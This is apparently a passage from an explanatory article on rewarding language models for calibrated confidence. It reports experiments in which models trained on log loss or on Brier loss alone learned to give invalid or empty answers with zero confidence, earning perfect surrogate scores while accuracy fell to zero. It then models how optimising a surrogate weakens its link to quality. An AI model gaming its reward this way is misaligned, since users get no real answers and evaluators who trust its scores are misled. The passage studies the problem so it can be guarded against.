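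To test whether a model would learn to exploit the log reward, Damani and colleagues built a task in which good answers were rare. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of zero. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, on 10,000 examples.

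| Reward | Accuracy | Brier loss of the stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and Brier loss | 34.4% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Correctness and log loss | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model trained with log loss gave the invalid answer almost every time. Evaluators who ranked the two models only by their stated confidence would put that model first, with a perfect score.

The problem didn't appear in a more realistic test. Damani and colleagues trained models on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. During training, they removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the models would often have to be uncertain. They then tested the models with all the necessary paragraphs present.

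| Reward | Accuracy | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Correctness and log loss | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Both combined rewards greatly improved calibration, and the model trained with log loss kept trying to answer. It was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the model trained with Brier loss, but with 1,000 test questions the gap could be due to chance. Damani and colleagues think that whether a model learns to exploit the reward depends on the data and the model's size. On mathematics problems, adding Brier loss cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.7% compared with 72.9% without it.

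Brier loss fails too if it is the whole reward. When Damani and colleagues further trained the model with 63.0% accuracy on Brier loss alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to about zero. When they applied the same reward only to the part of the output that assessed and stated the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the calibration error was 0.08. A proper loss works as a reward for honest confidence in an answer, but it is dangerous if the model can lower the loss by choosing a worse answer.

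### Choosing the best of many versions

Even an imperfect surrogate can help evaluators choose between versions, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose quality and the surrogate score, such as minus the log loss, are jointly normal across versions with correlation r, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. A version with a surrogate score of s then has an expected quality of r × s. If evaluators pick the best of k versions on the surrogate, the expected quality of their choice is

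r × (expected maximum of k standard normal variables)

The best surrogate score among ten versions is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between surrogate score and quality is r = 0.5, the version with that score is expected to be only 0.77 standard deviations above average in quality. Testing 100 versions instead of ten raises the chosen version's expected surrogate score by another 0.97 standard deviations, but its expected quality by only 0.48. With two versions, the one with the better surrogate score has higher quality two thirds of the time.

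Evaluators can do better if they can measure quality directly for a few versions. If they measure the three of the ten versions that do best on the surrogate and choose the one with the highest quality, the expected gain rises from 0.77 to about 1.3. Measuring all ten would raise it to at most 1.54.

These figures assume that r stays the same, but a builder who works to improve the surrogate can lower it. Suppose a version's surrogate score is the sum of a part that also improves quality and a part that doesn't, such as the gain from tuning confidence levels to the test questions. Quality also has a part that the surrogate doesn't measure. If all these parts vary equally and independently, r is 0.5. Now suppose the builder tries many more ways to tune the confidence levels, which doubles the standard deviation of the part that affects only the surrogate. The correlation falls to 0.32, and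 the version with the best surrogate score out of ten is only 0.49 standard deviations above average in quality, although its surrogate score is better than before.

Stronger optimisation can produce versions outside the range in which anyone measured r. Among models that all attempt to answer, a lower Brier loss on the stated confidence may well go with better answers. But the models that Damani and colleagues trained only on that loss reduced it to zero by no longer attempting to answer, so a correlation measured on earlier models would not have predicted their quality. Evaluators who reward a surrogate therefore need to keep measuring quality directly on new versions, especially those with unusually good scores.
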